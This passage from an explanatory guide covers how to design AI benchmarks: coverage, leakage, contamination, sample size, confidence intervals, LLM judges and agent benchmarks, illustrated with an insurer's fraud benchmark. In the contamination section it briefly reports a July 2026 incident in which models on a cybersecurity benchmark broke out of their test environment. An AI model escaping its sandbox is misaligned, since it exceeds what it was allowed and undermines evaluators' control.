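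GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. The paper gives two accounts of how people checked these results. In the main text, two people checked 90 tasks, while in the appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark. Both accounts report about 90% agreement. But the students judged GPT-5's answers instead of sorting the tasks themselves, which probably made agreement more likely. Some tasks also fit two domains, such as building a music recommendation system, which could be media work or computing.

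| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks mapped | Domains covered | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional work from many fields) | 220 | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 9 | 9 | 21.7% | 17.1% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 2,294 | 300 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| WebShop (errands on a mock shopping site) | 12,251 | 300 | 8.7% | 12.2% |
| All 43 benchmarks | 72,342 | 10,288 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

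A large benchmark can therefore have very low coverage. GDPval's 220 tasks cover 11 of the 23 job families, while WebShop's 12,251 tasks cover two. The WebShop figure is based on only 300 of its tasks, but the rest would probably add little, because when the team replayed its stopping rule on those 300 in random order, the rule stopped after about 14 tasks on average.

The team also found a large mismatch in proportions. Most of the benchmark tasks belong to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of US workers. The team estimates that management work is 88% digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples cover it. By the same estimates, legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3% of the examples, and architecture and engineering is 71% digital and has 0.7%. The skills the benchmarks focus on are getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment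 when weighted by importance. Few of the tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues think the mismatch arises because programming tasks are easy to specify and check. This is plausible, but the study measured which kinds of work the tasks cover and did not test why people wrote them. The mismatch is not a flaw in SWE-bench, whose target population is software repairs. It becomes a problem when someone uses such benchmarks to claim that agents can do "work" in general.

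Coverage is a weak standard on its own because a job family counts as covered if it has a single task. A benchmark with 23 well-chosen tasks could reach 100% coverage. Wang and colleagues add that a task can be relevant to a job and still be much simpler than the actual work, and 27% of the tasks needed only one skill.

A benchmark can also have gaps within a single subject. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a tool for searching the items of more than 20 benchmark suites. When they changed a search from programming in Python to programming in Go, the number of items dropped sharply. A score for "programming" may therefore mainly measure skill in Python. The insurer could look for such gaps by counting the items for each combination of claim type and fraud scheme and comparing the counts with its records.

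### How an average hid errors in face analysis

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The face datasets of the time consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people (*Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models*, 2021), so they built their own. It contained 1,270 images of government officials from Iceland, Finland, Sweden, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa (*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, 2021).

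All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), error rates for this group exceeded 30%, while the programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men. An average can hide this gap. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test set and a program is wrong about 34% of them but only 1% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 2.65%.

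The explanation is more likely to be a feature that goes with skin tone in these photos, such as hairstyle, facial structure or make-up, than skin tone itself. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes an experiment that changed only the skin tone in photos, which had very little effect on the programs' answers. A test set balanced by skin tone can therefore reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

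The companies named in *Gender Shades* have since updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps. Better test data also exist, such as Sony AI's FHIBE, which contains more than 10,000 images of people who consented to their use (Nature Asia, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Hutiri and Hoag (2025) write in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that it is meant to vary cameras and surroundings as well as people.

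Face recognition, which decides whether two photos show the same person, is a different task with a similar problem. In 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page now gives error rates by age, sex and race. But better measurement hasn't prevented careless use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches by March 2026.

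### Splitting data into training and test sets

Researchers usually divide data into training and test sets by assigning each record at random. This works when the records are independent, but related records are likely to end up split between the two sets. A system can then do well on the test by recognising what it has already seen in training, a problem known as leakage.

Suppose one dishonest garage is behind 30 of the insurer's fraudulent claims. If 80% of all claims are randomly assigned to the training set and the rest to the test set, the chance that all 30 land in the same set is about 1 in 800. In almost every split, a model could learn the garage's name from the training claims and use it to flag the test claims, which wouldn't help it detect fraud by a garage it hasn't seen.

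Medical images have the same problem when several come from one patient. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) compared two ways of splitting images for detecting leukaemia. It measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. One model scored 0.920 with a random split and 0.880 when all of a patient's images had to stay on the same side of the split. A second model dropped from 0.916 to 0.878.

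The shared feature can also be a place and a date. *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) found that the port, berth and mooring date together almost determined the turnaround time. Under a random split, 97% of the ship visits in the test set matched a visit in the training set on all three, so a model could practically look up the result.

*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) shows how much the choice of split can matter. The task was to predict which lines of a program developers would delete sooner, and the score was roughly the share of pairs that a model put in the right order. The score was 0.83 when each file was kept entirely in either the training set or the test set. It fell to about 0.75 when lines that a developer had added in the same batch of changes were kept in the same set, and to 0.72 when the test lines came from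 a later period. Lines added together are often deleted together, so training on some of them helps a model predict the rest.

A grouped split keeps all records of one patient, customer or garage on the same side. A time-based split trains on earlier records and tests on later ones. The insurer should probably use both. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a score that drops sharply when a grouped or time-based split replaces a random one is a warning sign.

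The test period in a time-based split may be unusual. In the study of deleted lines, the score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cut-off dates, so the paper recommends using several dates and reporting the spread.

A split has to match the intended use, so a stricter one isn't always better. If next year's claims will come largely from the same garages, a test with only unfamiliar garages is harder than the real job. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), which covers 2,047 datasets, finds random splits adequate for typical datasets without a time structure. It has less evidence about groups, because most public datasets no longer contain the identifiers that would reveal them.

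Builders can avoid that last problem by replacing each customer's name with a random code, though this still carries some privacy risk. Barocas and colleagues recall that a Netflix competition dataset used pseudonyms, but researchers identified some subscribers by comparing their film ratings with public ones.

### Contamination

Benchmark builders don't control the split for language models. Developers train these models on large parts of the web, which may include the benchmark. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a system's training data. As with a leaking split, the test data are then no longer independent of the system.

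OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three models from different companies could each reproduce some of the benchmark's original repairs or problem descriptions word for word. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, and the correct repairs are also public. OpenAI tested the models by having GPT-5 question them about each problem for up to 15 turns. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of this recall. SWE-bench Pro had other defects, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

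Developers search their training data for copies of test items and remove them. They usually look for runs of words that a training document shares with a test item. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a search for runs of eight words that found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its data. The share of test items with a match is a better measure than the share of documents, because a few documents can match many items. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports removing only about 0.09% of the samples used in the later stages of training, yet these matched 6.0% of all the benchmark questions checked, in 22 of 30 benchmarks.

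Word matching also misses items that have the same content in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for such items. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. They probably undercounted the matches, because they searched only 1% of the earliest training data. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

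To see if this matters, they trained models on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. When these items made up about 4 in every 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. They estimated that rate from real training data but found no copies of MuSR itself there, so the experiment shows that contamination can raise scores, but not that it has raised MuSR scores in practice. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles barely changed, which suggests that the models had learned the benchmark rather than become better at reasoning in general. But Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those puzzles, so they were a weak check.

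In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure more directly. Each of 2,048 new programming tasks had four possible answers, and a model could learn the right one only by being trained on it. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to each half of the tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language, and some gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks. This is good evidence that exposure causes higher scores. But the training repeated each answer many times, and the effect varied too much to use as a general correction for contaminated scores.

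### Remedies and their costs

The obvious remedy is to keep the test items private. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that this blocks only one of five ways in which an answer can reach a model. Applied to a fraud benchmark, they look like this:

| Route | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The claim files are on the web | Keep the items private |
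| Derivative | The builders wrote the items from published court reports | Control the sources, or combine several |
| Temporal | The model's training data include the later verdict | Use cases still undecided when training ended |
| Distributional | The items are new, but follow a familiar template | Change names and numbers, and report the difference |
| Acquired | An agent finds the verdict online during the test | Cut off web access and read the logs |

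The last route depends on the individual test run, so builders can't rule it out in advance. Even isolation may fail. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their test environment.

OpenAI says that having experts write tasks privately, as it did for GDPval, takes a lot of resources. Outsiders can't inspect private items for errors, and *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even benchmarks with restricted access can reach training data indirectly.

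Benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding recent questions, which avoids direct contamination for a while. But somebody has to keep producing new ones, and scores from different years may not be comparable if the questions have changed.

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark builders put in their files so that developers can find those files and leave them out of training. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files. Adding one takes almost no effort, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that it doesn't stop a developer who wants to cheat. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used benchmarks, ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU, don't have a canary string.

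*Excess Separability* also recommends withholding a random part of the items when a benchmark is released. The insurer, for example, would publish 1,000 of its 2,000 claims and keep the rest private. Because the split is random, a model that does clearly better on the public items was probably trained on them. Creating a comparable set later is much harder, as researchers found when they wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems made to resemble GSM8K.

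This check can miss inflated scores, though. In the MuSR experiment, after models trained on copies of some items, their accuracy rose about equally on those items and on the others. The two parts would then show no gap, even though both scores were too high. Detecting such inflation requires a different benchmark of the same ability.

### When rare cases matter most

No benchmark can be fully representative. The insurer can't sample next year's claims, and fraudsters will invent schemes that its records don't contain. This is a reason to limit the conclusions drawn from the benchmark, but its items still need to be chosen carefully. A random sample of last year's claims supports a precise statement about last year, which a convenience sample does not, and anyone can then argue about how much has changed.

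Another objection is that a representative test set may be undesirable, because most claims are routine and a model's failures on a few unusual ones may do the most harm. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of AI agents include both frequent work and rare failures with serious consequences. Barnard (2025) goes further in *BenchMake*, presenting a program that finds extreme cases in a scientific dataset and puts them in the test set. The resulting test is demanding, but its score no longer estimates how a system would do on ordinary cases.

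Oversampling with known probabilities resolves much of this conflict. The insurer can include half of all its frauds, report how the model did on them, and still use weights to estimate performance on all claims. The overall estimate will usually be less precise than one from a simple random sample of the same size, because each honest claim in the sample represents 66 honest claims.

Weighting can't account for a scheme that has never appeared in the records. Investigators have to invent examples of such schemes, and the insurer should report the results on them separately instead of averaging them into the main score. If the insurer only wants to know which of two models is better, a less representative set may be enough, because rankings tend to be more stable than scores.

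## How many items a benchmark needs

A well-chosen sample can still be too small. The number of items a benchmark needs depends on the conclusion people want to draw. A few hundred may give a rough estimate of one system's score, while telling two similar systems apart can take thousands. Adding items doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from other parts of the test, such as who does the scoring.

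### The margin of error of a score

Suppose a system would get a share $p$ of the target population right, and the benchmark's $n$ items are a random sample of that population. Each item scores 1 or 0. An item's score is $1-p$ above the average with probability $p$, and $p$ below it with probability $1-p$, so its variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

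The mean of $n$ independent items has $1/n$ of this variance. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and $p$:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If $n$ is large, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ in 95% of samples. At 70% accuracy, this margin is about ±9 points for 100 items and ±2.8 points for 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

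Few benchmark papers report any uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about ±5.5 points. Benchmarks for AI agents are often small too. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) covers ten public agent benchmarks with between 45 and 607 tasks each. For an agent that solves half the tasks, the margin of error would be about ±15 points on the smallest benchmark and ±4 on the largest.

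The $n$ in the formula is the number of items that enter the metric, which may be far below the size of the benchmark. The fraud benchmark's most important number is probably recall, the share of frauds that a model catches. A random sample of 1,000 claims contains about 10 frauds, so a recall of 80% has a margin of about ±25 points. For a margin of ±5 points, the insurer needs

$$n = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 250$$

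frauds, and a random sample would have to contain 25,000 claims to include that many. This is the main argument for oversampling. With the 500 frauds in the insurer's stratified sample, a recall of 68% has a margin of about ±4 points.

### When the usual formula fails

The margin of ±25 points can't be quite right, since 80% plus 25 points is more than 100%. If the model caught all ten frauds, the formula would give a standard error of zero, even though ten cases can't prove that the model never misses one. The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is a poor approximation when there are few items or the score is close to 0% or 100%.

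Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often confidence intervals from small tests contain the true accuracy. They picked 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 tests for each at sizes from 3 to 100 items. With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the test's own results, were also too narrow.

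One solution is the Wilson interval, which contains every value of $p$ that is reasonably compatible with the measured score $\hat{p}$:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 8 frauds out of 10, the Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%, and for 10 out of 10, from 72% to 100%. A simple Bayesian interval, which treats all accuracies as equally likely before the test, worked about as well in the simulations. With 700 right answers out of 1,000, the Wilson interval and the usual one differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the choice matters only for small sets, but these are common because good items are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite a benchmark of 510 contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to label.

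Metrics other than accuracy can need many more items. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) studied a measure of whether two classifiers, or a classifier and a person, make mistakes on the same images. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and with 400 images its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference earlier work had found between humans and machines. When the team added intervals to earlier results, the gap between humans and machines held up, but many differences between vision models were too small to distinguish from noise.

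### Comparing two systems on the same items

Suppose system A scores 72% and system B scores 70%, each on its own sample of 1,000 items. The variances of the two scores add up, so the margin of error on the 2-point gap is about ±4 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

If both systems take the same 1,000 items, the comparison is much more precise. For each item, subtract B's score from A's. The result is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 if they agree. Call the average difference $\delta$ and the share of items on which the systems disagree $d$. The average of the squared differences is then $d$, so the variance is $d - \delta^2$ and the standard error of the gap is

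$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

If the systems disagree on 10% of the items, the margin is about ±2 points instead of ±4. The margin shrinks because items that are easy for both systems, or hard for both, add noise to each score, and that noise cancels when the scores are subtracted. Miller calls the improvement free because it takes no extra items.

Even so, 1,000 items would reveal this gap only about half the time. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference that exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. That requires

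$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where 1.96 keeps the rate of false alarms at 5% and 0.84 gives the 80% power. For a 2-point gap and 10% disagreement, the answer is about 1,950 items. With separate samples, two systems that score about 70% would need about 8,200 items each. Other cases look like this:

| Gap to detect | Same items, 5% disagreement | Same items, 10% disagreement | Same items, 20% disagreement | Separate samples, items per system |
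|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 | 33,000 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 | 8,200 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 | 1,300 |

The rate of disagreement therefore matters more than the difficulty of the benchmark. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between language models and versions of them compressed to use fewer computing resources. The median disagreement was 12%. The two versions had the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different items right in 128 of those. Unrelated models probably disagree more often, so comparing them would need more items.

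A test may find no significant difference between two systems because it has too few items, so that result doesn't prove they are equally good. To show equivalence, a team first has to state how large a difference it would tolerate. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points takes about 2,160 items on MMLU but only 750 on GPQA, a harder benchmark, because compression changed fewer answers on GPQA. These numbers are probably too low. The formula is meant to give 80% power, but the test has to rule out a difference of more than 2 points in either direction, so the power is only about 60% when the models are truly equal. Reaching 80% would take nearly 40% more items, or about 3,000 for MMLU.

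Outsiders can make paired comparisons only if they have the result on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing these results, which can also expose faulty items. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none came with item-level results for the tasks in question.

### Related items and repeated runs

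So far, the formulas have treated the items as independent. But reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which on a large benchmark come to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

$D_c$ is the sum, over the items in cluster $c$, of each item's score minus the average score. If a model tends to get items in the same cluster right or wrong together, the differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

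For the reading benchmark DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error of an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions were about as informative as 1,030 independent ones. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and clustering raised its standard error by a factor of 1.88. Similarly, if a model either catches or misses all 30 of the insurer's frauds from one dishonest garage, they provide little more information than one case. Clustered errors also rely on the normal distribution, and Bowyer and colleagues found them unreliable for small sets.

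Language models add another kind of noise, because they may answer the same question differently each time. If each question is asked $K$ times and its score is the average, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{K}\right)$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between questions and $V_{\text{within}}$ is the average variance between answers to the same question. Repeating the questions reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, which makes $V_{\text{between}}$ 1/12 and $V_{\text{within}}$ 1/6. Asking each question four times then halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. With a fixed budget of model runs, new questions are better than repeats. Repeats make sense when questions are expensive and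 runs are cheap.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature instead. Temperature controls how random the model's answers are, and lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variance between questions. In one of Miller's examples, removing the randomness triples that variance.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether the variance between questions counts depends on what the score is meant to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST known as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of that kind.

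Only $V_{\text{within}}$ contributes to the error in benchmark accuracy, because the set of questions is fixed. The error in generalised accuracy also includes $V_{\text{between}}$. If 200 questions have the same spread of difficulty as in Miller's example and each is asked ten times, the 95% margin is about ±1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and ±4.4 for generalised accuracy. More repeats would shrink the first margin towards zero but could not bring the second below ±4.0.

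NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The usual formula, the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$, gives a valid margin for generalised accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is enough for a contest that only has to name a winner on a fixed set of questions. The insurer needs generalised accuracy because its next claims won't be the ones in the test. Neither margin accounts for the possibility that next year's claims will be of a different kind.

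The NIST team's alternative is a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the probability that model $m$ gets question $i$ right is

$$P(y_{mi} = 1) = \sigma(\alpha_m + u_i), \qquad u_i \sim N(0, \tau^2)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $\alpha_m$ is the strength of the model and $u_i$ is the easiness of the question. The name "mixed" refers to the combination of fixed values for the models with random values for the questions, which here follow a bell curve with variance $\tau^2$. Averaging the probability over that curve gives the model's generalised accuracy.

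The team tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. On GPQA-Diamond, mixed-effects models gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to plain averages over repeated runs, but with narrower intervals. This precision depends on extra assumptions, and the intervals may be too narrow if the questions' difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution. The fitted model offers some ways to check this.

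Mixed-effects models also provide information about the questions. Chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how the models performed. Either people and models struggle with different questions, or the labels are wrong. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about tables and logical fallacies. Results varied more from question to question for the table problems, and more between attempts at the same question for the fallacies. More questions would therefore help most with the table problems, and more repeated attempts with the fallacies.

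### Estimating a score from fewer items

The factor models that check what a benchmark measures belong to item response theory, which comes from educational testing and can also make tests shorter. The common two-parameter version, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes as a foundation for testing AI systems, gives each item a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, meaning how sharply it separates weak systems from strong ones:

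$$P(x_{ij} = 1) = \sigma(a_j(\theta_i - b_j))$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of system $i$. An item contributes $a_j^2 P(1-P)$ to the statistical information about $\theta_i$, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. An item that a system has a 50% chance of getting right is about 13 times as informative as an equally discriminating one with a 98% chance. Most GSM8K problems therefore add little information about the ability of a model that scores 95% on the benchmark.

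Benchmark compression uses this idea, among others, to estimate the score on a full benchmark from some of its items. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject and cites evidence that less than 20% of the items in GSM8K, MMLU and LongBench can give results close to those of the full set.

A common way to shorten a benchmark starts with a table of earlier models' results on every item. Researchers group the items that the same models tended to get right, and pick one from each group. If earlier models almost always got 40 problems either all right or all wrong, one of those problems can stand in for all 40. Researchers then run a new model only on the chosen items, weight each result by the size of its group, and may use item response theory to predict the model's results on the other items. Adaptive methods choose each item based on the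 model's answers so far, though different models then take different tests.

Compression can have a smaller error than the ±9 points for 100 items because it uses information from earlier models and predicts benchmark accuracy, the score on the full benchmark, rather than generalised accuracy. Suppose 100 well-chosen items predict the score on 1,000 to within ±2 points. The full score would itself have a margin of ±2.8 points as an estimate of generalised accuracy, so the combined margin would be about ±3.4 if the two errors are independent. Compression can save most of the cost of running a benchmark, but it can't reduce the error that comes from having too few items in the full benchmark.

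The method also depends on the new model behaving like the old ones, so random sampling can do as well when the new model is much stronger. Ling and colleagues add that a subset can preserve the general order of models but reverse two that are close together. They conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark, and that comparisons with leaderboards and earlier papers still need full results.

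Standard item response models make further assumptions. A single ability explains the results, answers are otherwise independent, and a stronger system is more likely to get any given item right. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the last assumption. They ranked six language models by their overall results on a benchmark, ran each model 20 times on every item, and flagged the items where the results clearly broke the order. If the assumption held everywhere, at most about 5% of the items should have been flagged. They repeated the test with three sets of models:

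| Benchmark | Items that broke the order, across three sets of models |
|---|---|
| MATH | 4% to 8% |
| GSM8K | 4% to 28% |
| MMLU | 27% to 32% |
| GPQA | 48% to 58% |

A flag can mean that the answer key is wrong, and Hu and colleagues found such errors. It can also mean only that a weaker model happens to have learned something a stronger one hasn't. Two of the three sets had no models above 32 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the strongest systems. But for GPQA, it seems unsafe to assume that a single ability explains the results on each item.

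The insurer can't use these methods on a new benchmark, because no earlier models have been evaluated on it. After a few dozen have, a short version might be useful for weekly checks during development, with the full set kept for the final decision.

### Benchmarks scored by a language model

Essays and conversations have no answer key, so many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, calculates how many items such benchmarks need. Judges differ in which systems they favour, and more items don't average this out. Anand uses generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by its source. Leaving out some smaller terms for interactions and noise, the reliability of a ranking is

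$$R = \frac{V_{\text{system}}}{V_{\text{system}} + V_{\text{system}\times\text{item}}/n_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{system}\times\text{judge}}/n_{\text{judges}}}$$

A value of 1 means that all the variation in scores reflects real differences between systems. $V_{\text{system}\times\text{item}}$ is large when systems do well on different items, and $V_{\text{system}\times\text{judge}}$ is large when judges favour different systems. With one judge, adding items shrinks the middle term in the denominator towards zero but leaves the last term unchanged, so reliability can rise only to a limit.

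Anand estimated these ceilings from 350,000 judgments, in which judges scored each answer from 0 to 5. Researchers often aim for a reliability of at least 0.8.

| Items from | Ceiling with one of six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items | Ceiling with one of nine judges, including weak and old ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 |
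| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 |

The MT-Bench ceiling for current judges is 0.798, just below the target, so no number of items would be enough with a single judge. MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, with a 10-point scale and some reference answers, reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3 in a comparison that used a slightly different panel.

Many published improvements look small compared with this noise. Anand converted 60 of them to the 5-point scale, and their median was 0.28 points. With MT-Bench's usual 80 items and one judge, the smallest difference that could be distinguished from noise was 0.54 points, and all 17 published improvements on MT-Bench were smaller. That threshold is probably somewhat too high for those papers, since it comes from the panel with the weak judge and from generic instructions. It also includes disagreement between judges, which matters for a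 claim that one system is better in general but not for a claim that one particular judge prefers it.

Asking the judge which of two answers is better almost removed the ceiling, raising it to 0.99, although this experiment had only 11 systems and four judges. It also introduced a bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Builders can cancel much of this bias by running every comparison in both orders. But each comparison still gives a yes-or-no result, which has a large variance. With 500 items and one judge, the smallest detectable difference was about 10 points, while the median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points.

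### How many tasks to run for AI agents

An agent may take hours and many model calls to finish one task, so evaluators often want to stop early. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results in random order to see when part of a benchmark supports the same conclusion as the whole. For each pair of agents, the procedure could name a winner or leave the comparison open. A share of the tasks was enough if it met three conditions:

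- At most 5% of the conclusions were wrong in either direction.
- At most 5% of the conclusions came before the sample covered every group of tasks, such as every software project.
- At most 25% of the comparisons stayed open.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Share needed to find the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% |
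| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | about 500 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 300 | more than 95% |

On SWE-bench Verified, a quarter of the tasks kept errors low, but only because the procedure left 94% of the comparisons undecided. Part of the difficulty probably comes from the coverage rule, since a random sample can easily miss a small software project. With a slightly looser rule, 75% of the tasks were enough for SWE-bench Lite. If users only cared about whether an agent was more than 10 points better, 35% of the tasks were enough even under the original rule. The tau-bench result is weak evidence because it includes only four agents.

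Running the cheapest tasks first was a bad way to save money. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of tasks accounted for about 12% of the cost but never covered all the subject areas in the right proportions. Huang measures only agreement with the finished benchmark, and even all 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite may be too few to show which agent is better at repairing software in general.

More tasks may not settle that either. An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions, and some models work better with particular scaffolds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard with a formula much like Anand's, with scaffolds in place of judges. Rankings of complete agents were very reliable (0.94 to 0.99). For rankings of the underlying models, reliability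 ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and infinitely many extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 web-browsing tasks, it would have risen only from 0.148 to 0.153.

These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, but the formula still implies that a team comparing models should add scaffolds before it adds tasks. If the team wants to know which models are good at many kinds of agent work, it should also spread its tasks over several benchmarks. For the same number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of 0.75 with all nine benchmarks and 0.44 with one. Their combined estimates also matched the rankings on four other benchmarks better than plain averages did, though three of those comparisons included only six or seven models.

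Running all nine benchmarks in full costs more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each is projected to cost $8,144 and still give a reliability of 0.71. That is a good price for a rough ranking, but the scores on individual benchmarks would mean very little, because a score of 50% on 14 tasks has a margin of error of about ±26 points.

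## Labels, answer keys and automatic checkers

A margin of error is calculated as if every answer were marked correctly. Many current benchmarks fall well short of that. In one popular programming benchmark, nearly a third of the tasks have a fault that can make the mark wrong.

### Where ground truth comes from

The cheapest way to label items is to show each one to a single annotator, a person who assigns the label. Many builders ask several annotators and keep the majority label, as ImageNet's builders did. Others use adjudication, in which a more senior person labels the items on which annotators disagree. For the fraud benchmark, two claims handlers could label each claim, and an investigator could decide the ones on which they disagree. If the investigator saw only those, claims to which both handlers gave the same wrong label would go unreviewed, so the insurer should also send the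 investigator a few claims on which the handlers agreed.

Difficult questions need an answer key written by experts. When a system produces something more complicated than a label, such as a program or a report, benchmark builders need a way to judge outputs they haven't seen before. They can write code to test the output, have people grade it against a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer), or have a language model grade it.

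| Source of ground truth | Main cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | One judgment per item | Have someone else relabel a random sample |
| Majority of several annotators | Three or more judgments per item | Measure how often they agree |
| Adjudication | Two judgments, plus a senior one where they differ | Adjudicate some agreed items as well |
| Expert answer key | Expert time | Have another expert solve the items without the key |
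| Test program | Writing the tests | Run solutions known to be right or wrong |
| Rubric | Writing the criteria, then a grader's time for every answer | Have two people grade the same answers separately |
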